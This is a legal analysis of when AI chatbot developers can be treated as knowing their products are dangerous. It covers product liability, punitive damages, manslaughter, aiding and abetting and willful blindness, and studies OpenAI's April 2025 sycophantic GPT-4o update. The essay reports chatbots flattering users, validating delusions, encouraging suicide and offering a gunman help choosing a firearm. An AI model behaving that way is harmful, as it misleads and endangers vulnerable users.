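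A design claim also requires a product. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically seen software as a service. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on the book needed liver transplants. Advocate Magazine reports that courts in Florida and California have recognized chatbots as products, but the California ruling it cites was about social media. If a court decides that a chatbot isn't a product, an injured user can still sue for negligence.

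### Risks a developer could have discovered

The plaintiff in *Carlin* said that the prescription drug Halcion had injured her and that its manufacturer, Upjohn, had failed to warn of the danger. Upjohn argued that drug companies should be liable for missing warnings only if they had been negligent. The court rejected this argument and held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that was known or "reasonably scientifically knowable" when it distributed the product. The court had already adopted this rule for products in general in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), an asbestos case. Constructive knowledge is therefore enough, and manufacturers are held to the best generally recognized science of the time, even if no one at the company had read it.

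This standard is stricter than negligence. A manufacturer whose own tests contradict the published research might reasonably decide not to warn, and so defeat a negligence claim. It would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger, even if no competitor gave a warning. So a developer could not rely on a reassuring internal evaluation if outside researchers had already established the risk.

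The manufacturer doesn't have to warn of speculative or negligible risks. It can also offer evidence that a scientist doing state-of-the-art research could not reasonably have concluded that the product caused the harm. For chatbots, much depends on the injury and the date. Sycophancy itself was plainly knowable by late 2023, when Sharma and colleagues published their study. A developer could plausibly argue that psychotic breakdowns were still a speculative risk then, but that argument weakened as reports accumulated in 2025. Developers also update their chatbots often, so a court may have to determine which version the user had and what scientists knew when the company released it.

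A developer's actual knowledge matters most when it is ahead of the published science. If the developer's own experiment shows that a model worsens delusions and nobody else has studied the question, the developer can't defend itself by saying that other scientists had no way of knowing.

Kennard thought the majority's rule was too broad. The majority described "knowable" in several ways and set no minimum probability of harm, so she expected manufacturers to warn of every conceivable danger and bury the warnings that mattered. She would have let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it had acted reasonably. The majority answered in part that warnings about prescription drugs go to doctors, who can judge them. Her objection is stronger for chatbots, because there is no doctor to judge the warnings for the user, and people who see ten warnings every time they open an app will soon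 stop reading them.

### Negligence

If the developer never thought of the risk, the plaintiff has to show that a careful developer would have tested for it, and that the test would have found it. If the developer already knew of the risk, the only dispute is over what it did next. In the earlier example of a $100 million fix that would prevent 20 deaths, a developer that declined the fix after calculating its cost and benefit would have a very weak defense.

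### Penalties for unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead people before ordering it to stop. Civil penalties are harder to obtain. Under one route, the Penalty Offense Authority, the FTC must prove both that the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive under the FTC Act and that the agency had already condemned such conduct in a written decision.

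The National Law Review explains that, for violations of the agency's rules, knowledge can be actual or "fairly implied" by the circumstances. The maximum penalty rose to $53,088 per violation in January 2025, so 10,000 violations could in theory cost a company about $531 million.

Here, the developer must know that its conduct is unlawful. A developer might have clear evidence that its chatbot hurts people but not know that the practice responsible is unlawful, because the FTC has never condemned that practice. But the FTC has long condemned unsupported health claims. It would therefore have an easier case against a developer that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression without good evidence than against one whose chatbot merely flattered people.

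State laws can require less knowledge. Florida's consumer-protection statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, but a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

### Punitive damages in California

California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages when the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant has been guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. That standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond a reasonable doubt."

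- Malice is either an intention to injure the plaintiff or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety.
- Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights.
- Fraud is an intentional misrepresentation or concealment of an important fact the defendant knew, with the aim of depriving someone of property or rights or otherwise injuring them.

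A suit over a harmful chatbot would most likely rely on conscious disregard. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Practical certainty isn't required, so the developer in the last section that was 60% sure its chatbot would kill someone could have consciously disregarded the danger, even though it did not "know" this in the strict sense. The conduct must also be despicable, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946*, a model jury instruction. A developer that took a risk seriously, spent money on reducing it and misjudged the result would probably not meet this standard.

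When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent committed the wrong, authorized it, approved it afterward, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. The California Supreme Court defined "managing agent" in *White v. Ultramar* (1999). Thomas White said the company had fired him from his convenience store job for testifying at a former manager's unemployment hearing, while the company said it had fired him for taking a soda without paying. A jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

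The court held that a managing agent must have enough independent authority that their decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy." The power to hire and fire isn't enough by itself. The zone manager who had fired White met that test, so the court upheld the award. The test doesn't depend on job titles, because a company could then avoid punitive damages by giving its policymakers junior titles.

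At an AI developer, a safety researcher who discovers that a model encourages delusions is unlikely to be a managing agent, and so is a product manager who only carries out a launch plan. An executive who decides which tests every model must pass before release probably is one. If that executive reads the researcher's report and releases the model without a fix, the plaintiff can argue that the company itself consciously disregarded the danger. If the report never reaches such an executive, the plaintiff may win compensation but no punitive damages.

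In California, when the user has died, relatives suing for their own loss can recover punitive damages only if the death resulted from a homicide for which the defendant has a felony conviction. But the user's estate can usually pursue the claim the user would have had, and it can recover punitive damages on that claim without a conviction.

### Manslaughter and assisting suicide

Under the Model Penal Code, manslaughter generally requires recklessness, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer was aware of a serious risk to life. Some states require less. California's involuntary manslaughter law covers a death caused by gross carelessness. In Florida, where Uthmeier is investigating OpenAI, manslaughter by culpable negligence can be based on a course of conduct that the defendant should have known was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Prosecutors in these two states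 therefore don't have to prove that the developer knew of the danger. But jurors must be sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and they would be far more willing to convict a developer who did know.

The best-known American conviction for causing death through words involved much more specific knowledge than a developer normally has. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge found Michelle Carter guilty of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Carter knew who he was, what he was doing and that he was wavering. A developer decides to release a model long before the fatal conversation, and that decision affects millions of other conversations too.

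Crimes of assisting suicide fit proxy-optimized models even less well. California makes it a felony to *deliberately* aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide, and Florida treats deliberate assistance as manslaughter. Criminal law doesn't recognize a mental state in a chatbot, so the prosecutor would have to show that a person or the company acted deliberately. If a developer trained its model to win approval and the model sometimes encouraged suicide, the developer did not deliberately encourage anyone to die. Even if the developer had been warned that this might happen, its conduct would look more like recklessness.

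### Helping someone else do wrong

People can also use a chatbot to hurt others. Meyer reports that the man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before the attack. He asked how many deaths would attract national press coverage, and the chatbot offered to help recommend a firearm. The victims could claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the gunman, but that claim usually requires more than proof that a company knew some of its customers were dangerous.

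An ordinary merchant isn't responsible for its customers' crimes merely because it knows that some of them will misuse its goods. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels. The court had "little doubt" that such sales happened and that the manufacturers knew it. It still unanimously rejected the suit, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers wanted the sales to succeed and acted to bring them about.

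The court had used similar reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS supporters were using the platforms, and allegedly could have done more to remove them. But they had treated these supporters like their billion-plus other users, without encouraging or favoring them.

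By contrast, in 1943 the court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a doctor who distributed it illegally. The doctor bought at least 300 times as much as an average physician needed. The pharmacy encouraged his purchases with bulk discounts and high-pressure selling after federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

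In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 25, 2026), the Supreme Court went further for copyright, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Over about two years, Cox, an internet provider with some six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices linking customers' connections to illegal music sharing. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed.

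All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to the majority's rule. She wrote that it would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who admitted that a competitor had cut him off for piracy. Sotomayor would have allowed sufficiently specific knowledge to prove intent, as when someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. But Cox knew only which connections were involved, not who was using them. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority apparently abandoned a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

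A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), argues that companies have little reason to reduce harm to others while the activity is profitable, and that the court gave gunmakers even more protection by treating their conduct as a mere failure to act. The gun and copyright rulings interpret particular federal laws, so they don't control every injury claim under state law. But the worry about making merchants responsible for their customers' crimes applies well beyond those two areas.

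A chatbot helps a would-be attacker more directly than the platforms in *Taamneh* allegedly did, since it composes a reply to the attacker's own question, but this doesn't show that the company wanted the attack to succeed. The victims would do better to argue that OpenAI was negligent in designing or supervising its chatbot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out that Mexico couldn't make this argument because a federal statute protects gunmakers from ordinary negligence claims over criminal misuse. No equivalent statute protects chatbot developers, though they can still argue that the gunman's own decision was the real cause.

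If a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking medication and the user is injured, the claim is that the company's own product caused the injury. The rules on aiding and abetting don't protect the developer from that claim, even if the final harmful act was the user's, because no third party wronged the user.

### Defenses that work whatever the company knew

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the company had been told about the harmful posts. Knowledge may therefore make no difference in a suit over what other people post on a feed. The case for protecting chatbots is weaker because a chatbot composes its own answers. Recommendation algorithms fall in between. Mayer Brown's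 *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains that in *Gonzalez v. Google* the Supreme Court declined to decide how far Section 230 goes.

The First Amendment can protect speech even when the speaker knows that someone may act on it. To punish a speaker for inciting a crime, the government must show that the speaker intended imminent lawless action and that it was likely to follow. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but allowed the ban on assisting it. A separate question is whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Plaintiffs can try to avoid that question by suing over design decisions, such as training on thumbs-up ratings or failing to check users' ages, instead of the chatbot's words.

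Causation may be the hardest problem. In California, as Ayanian notes, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In the earlier comparison, 80,000 of the released chatbot's 800 million users would suffer the injury, but only 1,600 of them because the developer didn't release the safer version. Proving that the developer knew these figures would not prove causation, because any one of the 80,000 would probably have been injured anyway. The statistics alone would give each of them only a 2% chance of being one of the 1,600, far below the "more likely than not" standard.

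Conversation logs can help a plaintiff overcome those odds, for example by showing that the chatbot introduced a delusion the user had never mentioned. Suicide cases are harder still because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions. A state seeking penalties for deceptive statements can often avoid having to prove causation, since it may need to show only that the statements were deceptive, not that they injured anyone.

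An injured user seeking compensation should usually focus on the defect and its link to the injury, since proof of what the developer knew is helpful but seldom essential. Claims for fraud or for aiding someone else's wrong are exceptions. A plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to punish the developer usually has to show what particular people knew. Insurance may cover compensation for an accident, but California doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so the company has to pay those itself.

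## When does avoiding the facts count as knowing them?

A developer that suspects a problem with its model can avoid confirming it, for example by cancelling a test or telling staff not to look. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American courts can treat someone who does this as if they had known the truth. The person must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine matters most for crimes and claims that require knowledge, such as fraud. It adds little to a product liability suit or a manslaughter charge, which usually require less.

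### From a hidden compartment to a copied fryer

In 1899, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a bank officer acts willfully in certifying a bad check if he purposely keeps himself ignorant of whether the customer has the money. The best-known modern case on deliberate ignorance is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he hadn't known the marijuana was there, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to suspect what it contained, and had avoided making sure so that he could deny responsibility if he was caught.

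The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. It also noted that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are slightly unsure of, and it expected drug traffickers to exploit a rule that excused couriers who didn't look.

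The majority relied partly on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, the looser rule for facts under which awareness of a high probability is usually enough. This rule is supposed to cover willful blindness, but in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch shows that it fits badly because it doesn't require the person to have avoided anything. For example, someone who is 60% sure that a suitcase contains drugs and has no way to check may count as knowing, while someone who is 35% sure and refuses to look may not, even though only the second person has chosen to stay ignorant.

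The U.S. Supreme Court gave the doctrine its current form in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no U.S. patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The attorney missed SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

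SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe its patent. Pentalpha replied that it hadn't known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. The court agreed that this kind of claim requires knowledge, but ruled by eight votes to one that willful blindness is enough. It set out two requirements:

- The defendant must personally believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
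- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may be much less than a high probability, and because indifference doesn't require any effort to stay ignorant. So neither recklessness nor negligence is enough.

Pentalpha still lost. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for other countries usually don't have American patent markings. The court could think of no reason for keeping information from the attorney except to prepare an excuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the court had never before let willful blindness replace actual knowledge, and that the ruling could extend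 to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

A chatbot developer could do something similar. Suppose it suspects that its model starts to encourage delusions after several hours of conversation. It hires an outside evaluator but supplies only short conversations and doesn't mention the suspicion. The evaluator finds nothing wrong. If the developer later cited the report to show that it hadn't known of the problem, a court could compare the report to the attorney's letter.

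### Whose belief, and how strong?

Courts seldom explain what "high probability" means. In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (2022), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons concludes that the drafters of the Model Penal Code almost certainly meant more than 50%, and perhaps considerably more. He doubts that most courts using the phrase realize this.

The belief must also be the defendant's own. The Supreme Court emphasized this in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false requests for federal money. Whistleblowers accused the SuperValu and Safeway pharmacy chains of reporting inflated prices to government health programs when many customers paid a discount price. The programs required the "usual and customary" price, and the companies argued that someone could reasonably have read this phrase to mean the higher one. The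 court unanimously held that whether the companies acted knowingly depended on what they actually believed when they submitted the claims. It didn't decide whether they had believed the claims were false.

Suppose a developer certifies to a federal agency that its chatbot meets a contract's standard for accuracy, while its managers believe that it doesn't. The developer couldn't escape liability just because its lawyers later found a reading of the standard that the chatbot met. But a developer that sincerely believed the certification, even foolishly, wouldn't have actual knowledge that it was false.

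The False Claims Act is one of the few statutes that explicitly treat avoidance as knowledge. It defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard of it, so the government could win against a developer that was only reckless. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, uses nearly the same "high probability" rule as the Model Penal Code. Simons points to a Minnesota law on environmental crimes that lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that someone took "affirmative steps" to shield themselves from relevant information.

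Most statutes that require knowledge don't mention willful blindness, so judges have had to read it into them. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought that willful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges shouldn't expand a law to cover people who merely seem just as guilty. He wrote the dissent in *Jewell* as an appeals judge and, 35 years later, the only dissent in *Global-Tech*. State courts have adopted the doctrine less often than federal courts. Simons lists decisions accepting it in Florida, Georgia and Indiana, among other states, while North Carolina has rejected it.

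### Knowing about the model without knowing about the injury

Courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge of a fact, but Simons reports that they have not applied it to results such as deaths, although in theory they could. The Model Penal Code, in the text reprinted by UMKC School of Law, applies its high-probability rule to the "existence of a particular fact." "This model validates delusions" states such a fact, because it is either true or false on the day of the release. The stricter test of practical certainty applies to predictions about results, such as "this model will cause someone's death."

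Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its model validates delusions, and it cancels the test that would settle the question. It believes the flaw, if present, has a 50% chance of causing a death, and that there is no chance of one otherwise. Its estimate of the overall chance of a death is therefore 40%. If a court treats the developer as knowing about the flaw, the 80% becomes 100%, but the chance of a death rises only to 50%. That may be more than enough for recklessness, but it is far from practical certainty.

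A prosecutor could try to get around this limit by describing the danger as a fact about the model. "This chatbot adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each user" is also either true or false on the day of the release. With 800 million users, that risk would make at least one death practically certain, and the prosecutor could argue that a developer treated as knowing the risk also knew this. But the Code requires that the defendant actually be aware that the death is practically certain, and a developer that only pretended not to suspect the risk may never have become aware of that. The argument would also remove the distinction between facts and results, because people can describe almost any future harm as a present risk.

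Injuries that have already happened are facts that a developer can avoid learning. If a developer expects its complaint inbox to contain reports of users in psychiatric hospitals, and for that reason stops anyone from reading it, a court could treat the developer as knowing what the reports would have revealed. Those reports wouldn't establish that the chatbot caused the breakdowns, but a developer that kept selling the same version after receiving them would have a hard time claiming it had no warning.

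Deliberate ignorance can also help prove murder by extreme indifference to human life, which doesn't require knowledge that anyone will die. In Simons's example, an arsonist turns off a video feed from a house because she doesn't want to know whether anyone is inside. Her choice is evidence of how little she cares about the people she may kill.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many users quickly complained that the new version flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. The next day, it began restoring the previous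 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post about the withdrawal, explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer post of May 2 gave an early assessment of the cause. The update had combined several changes, including the reward signal from thumbs ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

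*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It conflicts with OpenAI's account on an important point. Neither is a court finding. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the release as an honest mistake, and some of the employees spoke anonymously.

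**Did OpenAI believe the update was probably sycophantic?** OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." Its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers told the company that the new version's behavior felt slightly off.

According to OpenAI, however, these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. A feeling that something is slightly off is weak evidence of a belief that a model is probably sycophantic. The automated tests of the model's behavior and the A/B tests generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B tests preferred this version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily.

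The same results could have worried a careful reader. As in the café example, people may prefer a flattering answer, so a popular model could be either more helpful or more sycophantic. But an ambiguous result doesn't show that the people who read it believed the worse explanation.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the testers is more damaging for OpenAI. They report that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. If the team told the people deciding on the release that HH was sycophantic, OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged it in testing is hard to defend. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests and those people never learned of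 it. A plaintiff would then have to argue that the team's knowledge counts as the company's knowledge.

OpenAI had received a different kind of warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Some said it understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few of his deputies and asked them to look into them. The emails gave the company a reason to check how HH would behave, though they didn't reveal this themselves because they concerned earlier versions.

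**Did OpenAI deliberately avoid finding out?** A plaintiff's most important fact is that OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had started building sycophancy evaluations and hadn't finished them. A company that is slow to build a test may be careless without trying to stay ignorant. Altman also asked his staff to look into the emails, which suggests that he wanted to know more.

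The decision to release HH looks more like ignoring a warning than avoiding one. OpenAI asked expert testers for their opinions, received some unfavorable ones, and gave more weight to users' favorable reaction. Pentalpha, by contrast, withheld the information its attorney needed. If OpenAI's decision-makers understood that the testers were describing a serious danger, they could have been reckless in overruling them. A plaintiff who could prove this wouldn't need to show that the company had avoided information.

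OpenAI's conduct after the release also weighs against willful blindness. It monitored users' reactions for two days, concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and withdrew it. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. That gap would matter much more if someone had proposed such a search and OpenAI had refused because of what it might find. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times investigation reports such a refusal.

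The public evidence that OpenAI was willfully blind when it released HH is therefore weak. A plaintiff may have a better argument about the version that replaced it. OpenAI went back to a late-March release, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

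If this is right, OpenAI actually knew that GG was sycophantic, at least to some degree, and kept it as the default model anyway. A user harmed in May or June could therefore have better evidence of what the company knew than one harmed during the few days of HH. But this evidence would concern the model's behavior, and the user would still have to prove separately what the company knew about the danger to people.

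Several internal records could change this assessment:

- the messages in the Slack channel, with their dates and readers
- any proposal to delay HH for a sycophancy test, and the reply
- the reasons why the sycophancy evaluations weren't ready in April
- what Altman's lieutenants found when they looked into the March emails
- any analysis of whether users were returning to HH because it flattered them

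Georgetown Law's list of possible questions for AI companies includes similar topics, such as what a company knew about sycophancy before its latest releases, who was accountable for authorizing them, and how much the responsible executives' pay depends on user growth. A plaintiff could request records on these topics in discovery.

OpenAI would also find it harder to explain the same failure a second time. In May 2025, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good. If it later skipped those evaluations for a model its testers had criticized, it couldn't say it had never built them, and a plaintiff would ask who decided to skip them and why.

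### Is an unrun test a deliberate action?

*Global-Tech* seems to require more than doing nothing. The court referred to "deliberate actions" and criticized the lower court for not requiring "active efforts." But a footnote cites, with apparent approval, an appeals court decision under which it was enough that a defendant had strong warning signs and "intentionally failed to investigate." A prosecutor could cite that footnote against an AI company that relied on the main text.

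The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has struggled with this question. Simons describes three of its decisions. In *Carrillo* (2006), the court accepted that a purely mental effort to suppress one's curiosity could count as avoidance, but admitted that this is hard to distinguish from a lack of curiosity. It was more skeptical in *Macias* (2015), where smugglers had paid a man to take cash to Mexico. He had no need to know where the money came from, so not asking didn't make him willfully blind. The court added that a failure to ask can count if it is unnatural or violates a duty. In *Tantchev* (2019), it remarked that the law doesn't require every defendant to act like Curious George, the inquisitive monkey in children's books.

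Unlike the man in *Macias*, an AI developer has every reason to know how its own product behaves, and courts expect manufacturers to test for foreseeable dangers. If a developer normally runs a certain safety test on every model, skips it for the one model that worries its staff, and can't explain why, a jury might well find that it did so deliberately. If the industry has no such test, failing to run one is much weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance.

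The developer's reason for not running the test therefore matters a great deal. Sarch defines willful ignorance as deliberately failing to take reasonably available steps to learn the truth. Someone who meant to investigate but forgot or got distracted is not willfully ignorant. Simons adds that courts appear to require that the person aimed to avoid the truth, so knowing that a choice will leave you ignorant isn't enough.

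| Why there was no test | High probability of a problem? | Deliberate avoidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | No | No |
| Staff planned it but forgot | Possibly | No |
| Managers postponed it to meet a launch date | Possibly | Usually not |
| Managers cancelled it so that no damaging result would exist | Likely, but still needs proof | Yes |
| Managers cancelled it because it would have violated users' privacy | Possibly | Usually not |

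If nobody at the developer thought of the test, the developer had no suspicion to avoid confirming. It may still have been negligent, especially now that many researchers have published ways to measure sycophancy.

Postponing the test for speed is harder to classify. Suppose managers think the model is probably sycophantic and know that a test would take three days, but release it untested because a competitor is about to launch. They chose to remain ignorant, but only to release the model sooner. Under the usual rule, this looks like recklessness. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) argues that the law does too little about professionals who recklessly let themselves remain ignorant. He has proposed that doing this repeatedly should sometimes count as knowledge. If the managers postponed the same test before five releases in a row, his proposal could apply to them. It isn't current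 law, but even under existing doctrine, a jury could start to doubt that speed was the real reason.

Legal advice can make it more or less likely that a developer was avoiding the facts, depending on what the lawyer said. A lawyer might warn that a test would expose private conversations without users' permission. A developer who follows that advice isn't trying to stay ignorant, and could look for another test, such as one with simulated users. Or the lawyer might warn that the results would help plaintiffs and that it would be safer not to have them. Cancelling the test for that reason is close to what Pentalpha did, because the developer is preserving its ability to deny knowledge. Editing a study after researchers have finished it, as plaintiffs say Meta's lawyers did, is different because the researchers already know what they found.

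Federal courts disagree on whether prosecutors must prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense. According to Simons, the First and Eleventh Circuits appear to require this proof. The Ninth Circuit does not, according to the comment on its current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*. But the motive alone wouldn't be enough in any of these courts. If a company's lawyers routinely cancelled every optional study, including studies of features that nobody suspected, the cancellations wouldn't show that anyone had believed there was a problem.

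A developer may also have a respectable reason for not investigating. In *Heredia*, a 2007 Ninth Circuit case, a driver said she first suspected there were drugs in her car when she was on a highway and couldn't safely stop. Simons retells Sarch's example of a drug company that declines to study a rare side effect because the delay would keep a valuable drug from many other patients. Even if the company makes the wrong choice, its reasons are nearly good enough, and it is less culpable than a company that knows some patients will suffer severe harm.

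A chatbot developer could use this argument to defend skipping a two-year study of psychosis if its model was helping many people during that time. The argument is much weaker for a test that takes a few days. The developer could also release the model to most users and withhold it from those at highest risk while investigating.

### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Sarch illustrates the case for the doctrine with a fictional carmaker, CarCo. Its chief executive suspects, correctly, that managers are falsifying emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter again, and to avoid discussing it with engineers who might know the truth. If ignorance always excused people, executives like him could profit from fraud and escape prosecution by avoiding the evidence.

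Sarch also argues that people are culpable to the extent that their conduct shows too little regard for interests that the law protects. CarCo's chief executive recklessly carries on with a business that he suspects is breaking the law, and he violates a duty to inform himself before he continues. Together, these wrongs can show as little regard for others as the conduct of an executive who has read the proof. But Sarch thinks this is true only when the failure to investigate is culpable enough. According to the *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, willful ignorance seems less culpable when there is a justification or an excuse for it. Sarch would therefore restrict the doctrine to cases where the willfully ignorant person is as culpable as someone who knows.

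The theory works well for an executive who is nearly sure that a model encourages delusions, and who cancels the test because a bad result would delay the launch and cost them a bonus. This person seems to deserve no more leniency than a colleague who ran the test and launched anyway. But the first executive might have stopped the launch after reading transcripts in which the model told a frightened user to trust nobody. One rationale Simons discusses is that a willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even with full knowledge. That is plausible for a drug courier who has done the same job ten times, but less certain for a company releasing a new model. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH is some evidence that it wouldn't have released that version if it had known how users would react, though its decision to keep GG suggests the opposite.

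The doctrine does seem useful against people who plan ahead to stay ignorant. Simons cites an insider-trading prosecution in which Goffer told a recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where his stock tips came from. If the government ever asked, the recruit could say he had no idea. A colleague, Kimelman, joined in by joking that the source was a guy fixing a pothole. An appeals court held that the jury could consider whether Kimelman had consciously avoided the truth. An AI company's internal messages could contain similar evidence, such as jokes about a test that nobody wanted to run.

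The doctrine's critics worry about defendants whose conduct is much more ambiguous. Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell* compared the defendant to a child whose mother gives him a wrapped present on vacation in Mexico. The child may decide not to find out what is inside until he gets home, but he is innocent unless he has reason to believe it contains drugs. The jury instruction in *Jewell* didn't mention a high probability of drugs or tell jurors to acquit someone who actually believed there were none. Kennedy feared that jurors would convict Jewell because a reasonable man would have searched the car, punishing negligence as knowledge.

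Courts have answered part of this objection. The Ninth Circuit's current instruction includes both elements and bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was untrue or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish." It omits that recklessness is also insufficient, which matters because in studies Simons describes, ordinary people could reliably distinguish reckless conduct from negligent conduct but not from knowing conduct. He also cites research in which people often thought a defendant had acted on purpose when experts would have found only negligence or recklessness. The evidence gives some support to Kennedy's fear, but the danger that jurors will convict reckless people of knowing crimes is more clearly documented.

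Simons examined hundreds of recent cases and found that appeals courts often identify errors in willful blindness instructions but almost never reverse the convictions, commonly because they think there was enough evidence of actual knowledge. He is also concerned that prosecutors frequently use the doctrine in drug cases, which fall disproportionately on Black and Latino defendants, even though supporters present it as a way to prosecute executives with plausible excuses.

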